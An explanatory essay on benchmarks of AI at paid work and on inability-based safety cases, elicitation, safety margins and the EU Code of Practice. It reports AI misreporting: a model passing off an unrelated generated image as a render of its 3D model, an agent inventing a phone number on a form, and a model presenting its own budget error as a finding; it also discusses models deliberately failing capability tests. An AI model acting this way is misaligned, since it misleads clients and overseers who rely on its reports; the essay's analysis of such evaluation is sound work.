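Most benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers wrote. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. An AI system receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. In one project, the files include photographs of a pair of earbuds, and the finished work is a 3D model and five animations.

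For Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was 28.9 hours because a few projects were very large.

Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the original evaluation, three judges assessed each project and the majority decided. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but judges would often agree by chance when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time.

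The index leaves out much remote work. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Its designers excluded projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with the client, or results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Judges also had to be able to see or hear the results in a web viewer, which tilts the selection towards design, video, audio and architecture. The score is therefore weak evidence about jobs such as bookkeeping or tutoring.

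The published scores all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, although Scale AI says it scores models on only the 230 projects it keeps private.

| System | Projects accepted | Automation rate | Maximum budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork software | 10 | 4.17% | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | $50 |
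| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | $150 |

The first figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%, because it covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The Decoder reported that figure in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, so leaving them out could not have raised the rate much.

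According to unconfirmed reports from November 2026, the newer Fable 5.2 had a rate of 41.3%, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. That would be striking if human judges had applied the same standard, but much less so if an automated judge had produced the figure.

### Better models or a better setup

The last three systems in the table had advantages the earlier ones lacked. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that each model now runs in a strong commercial scaffold, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The agents can operate more than 30 professional programs and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision until it approves the work or the budget runs out.

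The first evaluation used a much weaker setup. Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour per project and little suitable software, so the 2.5% score probably understated what the models of October 2025 could do. But the researchers had already extended the time limit and added software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, and it still completed only nine projects, so those two changes alone evidently weren't enough to produce a high score.

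Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the easiest to compare because they used the same scaffold and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens also cost more, and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that few projects would reach them. So most of the rise from 20 projects to 38 probably came from the model. The rise from 10 to 20 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because both the model and the setup changed. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would show how much each contributed.

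The distinction doesn't matter to a client who wants an animation today, but it matters to someone extrapolating the trend, because the researchers can add a critic or remove a one-hour limit only once.

### The judge that passed too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the researchers also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted its strictness until its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. Then they tried it on two models that they had not used in the adjustment.

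The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times the human figure. For GPT-5.5, that meant 43 of 240 projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge accepted all 15 of those, it wrongly passed 28 of the other 225, and this error rate of about one in eight was enough to nearly triple the score.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argues that the automated judge fails because it is bad at operating such software, as are the agents it grades. The critic may also have contributed, because once an AI critic has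 removed the faults that an AI can see, an AI judge will find fewer of those that remain.

The judge still ranked models well, so it could track their relative progress between human evaluations, but it couldn't measure how much of the work a client would accept.

### Long projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose, and may have risen slightly. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

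If success doesn't fall with length, it doesn't drop to 50% at any length, so the index gives no meaningful time horizon. The result also makes METR's figures less useful outside software. A model that can complete a week-long programming task may still be unable to transcribe a three-minute song, and an employer can't tell which of her tasks it can do from how long they take people.

### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

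Epoch AI tested AI on its own employees' tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method as choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as AI improves. The researcher Anson Ho made the first attempt in February 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

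Kapoor and colleagues describe the same trial as a partial success. They report that the agents made some progress on transferring an article to the publishing site Substack and on copying a web interface, but failed at basic clicking and invented data. The two accounts are compatible because a researcher would count a half-copied web interface as progress even though an employer would consider the task failed.

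Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the larger October 2026 test, six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

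The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Fable 5.1, for instance, crammed too much into a graphic even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models were unable to do.

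By the zero-success formula, eleven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 24%, so they don't show that the leading models could never produce acceptable work of this kind. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can do is reasonable if the aim is to find out what remains difficult, but it means that the average can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

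In November, Hong tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees.

### Why partial scores rise first

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because some requirements are much easier than others. On a tax return with twenty points to check, a model might get the company's name, the dates, the arithmetic and the layout right and score 95%, but deduct a van in the wrong year. If later models improve only on the easy points, the partial score rises but an accountant still can't sign the return.

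When the requirements are about equally difficult, acceptance can rise as suddenly as success on a task with many steps, because the model has to meet every requirement in the same attempt. If it meets each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 80% it meets all ten in about 11% of attempts, and at 95% in about 60%.

Work that fails the standard can still save time. Let t be the time a person needs to do the task alone, c the time to check the AI's draft, r the time to repair a bad one and p the chance that the draft is acceptable. Using AI saves time on average if:

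c + (1 − p)r < t

Suppose an accountant needs eight hours to prepare a tax return, and an AI's draft takes her one hour to check and three to repair. Even if no draft is ever acceptable without repairs, she finishes in four hours. But if the errors are so hard to fix that she has to start again, she spends nine hours. People are also poor judges of whether a draft will save them time, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

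Checking an AI system's work can take more effort than any other part of the task. In One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to produce original academic research. It found a question, gathered public data and wrote a paper on how the fee for registering a company affects the number of new companies. Mollick spent less than an hour on it and thought the paper might be close to a real contribution. But it was 182 pages long, and nobody had fully checked the results. The model had also failed to register its plans in advance, though he had asked it to, and it wrote some of them after earlier results were in.

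The person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who checks the output. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 American workers in which 40% said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month. They or a colleague then had to redo it.

### Open-world evaluations

A conventional benchmark can also miss abilities. An agent that could complete a task may fail because a website requires users to prove they are human, and nobody can step in to help across hundreds of automated runs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", which use one or a few long, realistic tasks, preferably with real users or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

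In their first case, the researchers asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to make a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork: certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's forms. They ran two rehearsals to find faults in the setup, which took about eight hours of their work.

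The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on making and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it had already received. Someone interested in what AI may soon do would reasonably call this a success, but anyone who planned to leave the agent alone for ten days would have to call it a narrow failure.

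The agent also made up a telephone number when Apple's form asked for one, which could be seen in the record of the run but not in the result. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots had obvious formatting errors. Acceptance by an outside body therefore does not prove that the work is good. A tax authority, for example, may accept a return with an invented figure and question it only two years later.

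A single run is very weak evidence of reliability. The lower limit on the success rate after one success in one attempt is 5%, so a system that usually fails could easily have produced this result. Single runs are also no basis for ranking models, because the same agent may do much better or worse the next time. Repeating the test a year later doesn't give a fair comparison either, because by then the web may contain instructions that the first agent didn't have.

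It can also be unclear what a success demonstrates. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. After two weeks and about $20,000, the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. But the programs it produced ran slower than those from a standard compiler with optimisations switched off, and eventually new fixes kept breaking features that had worked. This was strong evidence that agents could sustain a long project, but much weaker evidence that they could build a compiler someone would want to use. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state beforehand which ability a success would demonstrate.

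### Tasks and occupations

Doing a job takes more than reliable success at a task. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks designed to measure economically valuable work.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia freelance projects | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
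| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable. On GDPval, experts preferred the AI's work to the professional's on 60% of tasks and called it a tie on another 14%. On APEX-Agents, an AI checks the work against a list of facts, and the designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models.

Brand and Burnham give good reasons not to conclude from GDPval's 74% that AI can do three-quarters of the work in 44 occupations. In all three benchmarks, the system gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result, whereas an employee has to find out what the client really wants, ask for missing information and change course when the client objects. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files needed for the task. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant documents and half-finished projects,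 which makes it more like a real office, though nobody knows how closely it resembles one.

Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs before replacing them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 24 hours of an accountant's 40-hour week, and checking its work takes her six hours. She can now do in 22 hours what used to take 40. She still meets clients, decides what needs doing and is responsible for the result, so AI has not learned to do her job. But a firm with nine such accountants and no new clients would need only five.

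Tests of separate tasks can be good evidence that demand for a kind of worker may fall, but they don't show that a system could replace any one of those workers. To support that stronger claim, a tester would have to give the system the whole role for months, with the usual interruptions, unclear requests and consequences for mistakes. Hinton made his forecast about radiologists without this kind of evidence.

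### What a claim of ability should report

Anyone claiming that a system can do paid work should at least name the system, including its scaffold and budget, and say where the tasks came from, what the standard was for accepting the work, and who applied it. They should also report how many attempts the system made and how many were accepted, any human help, the steps taken to detect leaked answers and cheating, and the full cost, including the cost of the time people spent checking.

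Reports of test scores should also explain any missing tasks. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. According to IBTimes UK, the leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. That rule may be sensible, but readers need to know about it to judge Astra's 5.5-point lead.

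The table compares a few of these facts across very different kinds of evidence. The last row gives the highest success rate consistent with each result at the 95% level, assuming the tasks are a random sample of similar work.

| | Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 | Epoch's October test, either leading model | iPhone app, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | One app |
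| Standard | A reasonable client would accept it | Epoch would accept it from an employee | Apple publishes it |
| Accepted | 38 | 0 | 1, with some human help |
| Lower limit on the success rate | about 12% | 0% | 5% |

None of these results comes near the reliability an accountant needs. To support the claim that she would sign at least 95% of a system's returns unchanged, she would need 59 correct returns in a row, each for a different company of the kind she serves. If one were wrong, she would need 92 correct out of 93. She should also mix the system's returns with returns prepared by people and have a colleague check them all without knowing which are which.

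## How much proof of inability a safety decision needs

The accountant wanted 59 correct returns in a row before trusting an AI system, because a wrong return would cost her clients money. When an ability is dangerous, the more harmful mistake is to assume that a system lacks it, so a claim of inability needs stronger proof than a claim of ability. How strong that proof must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

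### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that follows if people wrongly assume that a system lacks an ability. If the system has the ability with probability P, the expected cost of doing nothing is P × L. The precaution is worth taking when:

P × L > C, or P > C/L

If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1%, so a developer should skip the precaution only if it is at least 99% sure that the system lacks the ability.

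L is an expected loss, which is usually much smaller than the damage from the worst disaster. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and there is a 1% chance that somebody would use the ability to carry it out, L is $1 billion. A $10 million precaution then has a threshold of 1%. If the precaution would stop only half of such attacks, its threshold is 2%.

People who stand to lose different amounts from a wrong decision can reasonably act differently on the same test result. For example, an AI system might fail every attempt to break into a simulated company network, while the testers still think there is an 8% chance that it has the ability.

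- A forecaster has to answer yes or no, and either mistake would cost her the same. Her threshold is 50%, so she should say no.
- A security firm is wondering whether to try the system for checking its clients' networks. A trial costs $5,000 and would save $50,000 if the system worked, so the threshold is 10% and the firm should wait.
- A regulator is weighing the $10 million precaution against the expected loss of $1 billion. Her threshold is 1%, so she should require it.

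In the earlier example, the model failed in two independent setups, each with a 30% chance of hiding the ability, which left an 8% chance that it had the ability. Getting below 1% would take twice as many setups, since failure in a third would leave 2.6% and failure in a fourth 0.8%. If the setups have faults in common, so that each new one still hides half the abilities that the earlier ones hid, the tester needs six in total to get below 1%. For a threshold of 0.01%, she would need eight independent setups, and she is unlikely to find eight whose faults are unrelated.

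*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do when they accept a much higher probability of a minor fault than of a crash. Its example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe is 0.1% over the whole time a system is in use.

Rough estimates of P, C and L are often enough, though precise figures would be misleading. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. But a regulator who puts the threshold somewhere between 0.1% and 2% and the probability near 8% doesn't need to know either more exactly, because 8% is well above the whole range.

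### An inability argument, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a robber who might steal a diamond to illustrate the kinds of argument available for AI. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who is harmless wherever he is. In a control argument, the robber is in jail and is harmless only as long as the jail holds him.

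Goemans and colleagues apply an inability argument to hacking in the template they wrote with the AI Security Institute. They start by specifying a harm, including the attacker, method and target. In their example, someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit flaws in the computers behind critical infrastructure. They argue that testers can concentrate on the easiest ways to do serious harm, because a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

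That assumption may fail because an attack that is hard for people may not be hard for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Testers should include some attacks that suit AI, such as searching millions of lines of code for one flaw. They also can't list attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. The plan wouldn't work for a model with public parameters, because people would keep their copies.

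Next, the testers list the abilities that the harm requires. Here the attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If the system can't help with one of these steps, that is enough for the argument, unless the attacker could do that step himself or pay someone else to do it.

Nobody can safely test a model on a real power station, so testers choose proxy tasks. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. Failing a proxy task supports an inability argument only if any system that could cause the harm could also do the proxy task. Passing doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, because the proxy is usually much easier than the real task. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers who want to release a model have an incentive to choose tasks it does badly, and suggest that outsiders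 check the choice.

The testers then need to work at least as hard at elicitation as the attacker would, so a modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur but not if it is a government. Clymer and colleagues want testers to fine-tune the model on examples of people doing the proxy tasks. If the model still fails, they count that as strong evidence of inability, though not proof. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the model may be able to succeed by a method that they don't show. A very advanced model might also resist the training. The earlier rule for when to stop elicitation applies here too, with the attacker's resources as the standard.

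Finally, the testers compare the results with a threshold. In the hacking example, they measure how well non-experts and apprentice security workers do with only an internet search. The argument succeeds if help from the AI doesn't raise non-experts to the apprentices' level.

The comparison should use the highest success rate consistent with the results, not the observed score. Suppose apprentices solve 12% of the challenges and the AI system solves 2 out of 40, or 5%. The 95% upper limit on the system's success rate is about 15%, so the testers haven't shown that the system is worse than an apprentice. Several published negative findings also had too few trials to support the claims people based on them.

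### What the safety margin has to cover

Even a sound test measures a system only as it was when it was tested. Users may later build better scaffolds, give it new tools or train it further, and the developer may update it. An argument that the system can't do a dangerous task therefore needs a safety margin, which Clymer and colleagues describe as the gap in difficulty between the hardest task the system can do and the dangerous one. To measure this margin, testers also try the system on easier versions of the dangerous task and on parts of it.

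Suppose the attack to be prevented would take an expert 40 hours. Because an attacker can keep trying, the testers look for the longest attack that the system completes at least 1% of the time. That attack would take an expert one hour, which leaves a 40-fold gap. The testers allow a factor of two for measurement error, four for later tools and scaffolds, and two for fine-tuning by users. These factors multiply to 16, so the testers treat the system as if it could complete a 16-hour attack.

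The remaining gap is a factor of 2.5. If the developer keeps training the model, and the length of attack it can complete doubles every four months, the gap will close in a little over five months, so the testers have to repeat the test before then. If the system had started at three hours instead of one, the same allowances would give 48 hours, and the inability argument would fail.

These factors are invented, and real ones should come from records of how much earlier models improved after they were tested. In AISI's experiments, a larger token budget alone raised one model's 80% time horizon about sixfold, so a factor of four for tools and scaffolds may be too small.

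A published 50% time horizon would be a bad starting point for this calculation. By METR's formula with β set to 1, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a 40-hour attack about 2.4% of the time. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the tasks used to fit it, but a wide gap between a system's 50% horizon and the length of a dangerous task is clearly not a safety margin by itself.

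The margin also has to be larger when the tests are sparse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that each detect a certain level of danger. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests produce on average r detections for each level that the system has reached, the chance of underestimating its true level by more than d is:

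e^(−rd)

With one detection for every two levels (r = 0.5), there is a 5% chance that the system is more than six levels above the estimate. With two detections per level, that margin shrinks to 1.5 levels. A fault shared by all the tests would make the error larger, and Bova and colleagues concede that r is hard to measure. Still, the model gives developers a reason to pay for tests both near and well above the level they expect a system to reach.

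### Whether a margin can replace an upper bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because no principled method shows that testers have elicited everything it can do. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

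If a regulator had set the danger threshold at 50%, the first result would have seemed to leave a tenfold margin, and the scaffold would have eliminated it. This is a good reason to measure the margin by task difficulty rather than by the gap between two scores.

But a decision rarely requires certainty about the upper bound. The regulator needs the probability that the system has the ability to be below C/L, and a large enough margin can achieve that. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even though nobody has tried every possible scaffold on it. This argument would be much weaker for a frontier model that already does many of the component tasks.

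Barnett and Thiergart concede that, in principle, tests could assess the risk from human attackers, who can use only the abilities they bring out of the model. Testers may have an advantage over these attackers, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without refusal training. But the advantage disappears if the attackers steal the model or the developer publishes its parameters. The advantage also doesn't help with a system that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had found, or fail tests deliberately.

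### Decisions without proof

Inability arguments get weaker as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says that confidence in inability should fall as results approach the threshold, because errors in the proxies, the elicitation or the threshold then matter more. Developers would then have to rely partly on safeguards. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

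In July 2025, OpenAI stopped relying on an argument from inability for biology. Its framework rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* said the company had no definitive evidence that its new agent could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the decision in almost the same words.

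In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level of its framework, for hacking. It treated that doubt as a reason to act. Within a month, in September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level and rated it Critical.

But "cannot rule out" is not a usable rule by itself. Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability in any model, even GPT-2, so a company that took the phrase literally would put every model under its strictest controls. The phrase becomes informative when a developer also estimates how likely the model is to have the ability, or at least says which test result would have changed its mind.

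Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new ones. If Anthropic was wrong about CB-1, it has taken unnecessary precautions, but if it was wrong about CB-2, people may have access to a far more dangerous ability without the protections it calls for. The claim that the model has not reached CB-2 therefore needs more evidence and an explicit margin.

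### The biology trial

Tests of a model by itself can't show how much it would help a person at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of that help in 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease.

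The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

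The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is weaker evidence than that of an analysis planned in advance.

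The AI group also did better on partial results. In that group, 69% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Partial success often rises before complete success, so a regulator should take these results as a warning even though the main comparison showed no benefit.

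The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to do this work. It also makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase on a typical task, unlikely under these conditions. But it can't exclude a smaller effect that would matter for safety. If 1,000 people attempted an attack and one of them would succeed without AI, a 2.62-fold increase would add 1.6 successful attacks.

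Participants had an easier job than a real attacker because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers divided the work into separate tasks. But paid students are probably less determined than an attacker, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which makes the results more relevant to the worst case. Even so, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk.

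The results don't cover 2026 models either. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. The researchers published their results six months after the trial ended, which was fast for an experiment of this size but slow compared with AI progress. Anyone who relies on such trials needs a safety margin for how much models may have improved since.

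OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High while this trial was still running, and the results don't show that the company was wrong. A model that helps with laboratory tasks may still be unable to help someone cause severe harm, but results this uncertain could not have brought the probability that it could do so below a threshold of 1%.

### What Europe's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks. They can comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

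*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires developers that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match the elicitation skill of the attackers they are concerned about and the tools that users are likely to have, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Their test teams need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

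Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but doesn't specify its size. Two developers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test result and both claim to comply.

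Each developer must justify its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office and say what would make the justification fail. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is rather few, because if refusals caused 10% of a model's failures, five randomly chosen failures would include no refusal 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should when a developer cites failures as evidence of safety.

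Public reporting was patchy before enforcement began. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the published reports of eight developers with the Code's requirements. It listed elicitation measures for only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). OpenAI said it had used further training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but didn't say in which tests. The other developers may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't check unpublished work and so can't give them credit for it.

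### What excess caution costs

The threshold C/L rises with C, which should include everything people lose because of the precaution. Goemans and colleagues make the related point that an acceptable level of risk also depends on a system's benefits. Suppose a developer receives a million biology requests a week, and ten come from people who intend harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 legitimate requests a week. Some will come from students who can look up the answer elsewhere, but others may come from people working on a vaccine.

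Too much caution can also make people less safe. A system that can find flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the company that has to fix those flaws. If the developer withholds it from both, the flaws remain for someone else to find. If an equally capable model is freely available without safeguards, restricting this one prevents less harm.

The best precaution for a developer to choose depends on how likely the system is to have the ability. The table assumes an expected loss of $1 billion if the system has the ability and nobody takes any precaution. The last three columns show the cost of each precaution plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

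| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Total at 1% probability | At 8% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 10 | 80 | 500 |
| Monitor use | 1 | 20% | 9 | 65 | 401 |
| Filter requests | 10 | 70% | 13 | 34 | 160 |
| Serve only vetted customers | 50 | 95% | 51 | 54 | 75 |
| Withhold the system | 300 | 100% | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With these invented figures, monitoring is best at 1%, filtering at 8% and vetting customers at 50%. Withholding the system would be best only if the expected loss without precautions exceeded $5 billion. That could be true of an ability to help make a weapon that might kill millions of people, but not of most abilities that developers test for. Weak evidence of a dangerous ability can therefore justify a cheap precaution without justifying withholding the system.

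A precaution also does less harm if the developer can reverse it. A company can remove a filter after further tests, but it can't recall published parameters. When the evidence is unclear, the company can therefore start with stricter controls and relax them as results come in. It has to schedule the next test and say in advance what result would let it remove the controls. Otherwise, users will remain subject to a precaution that nobody has checked is still necessary.
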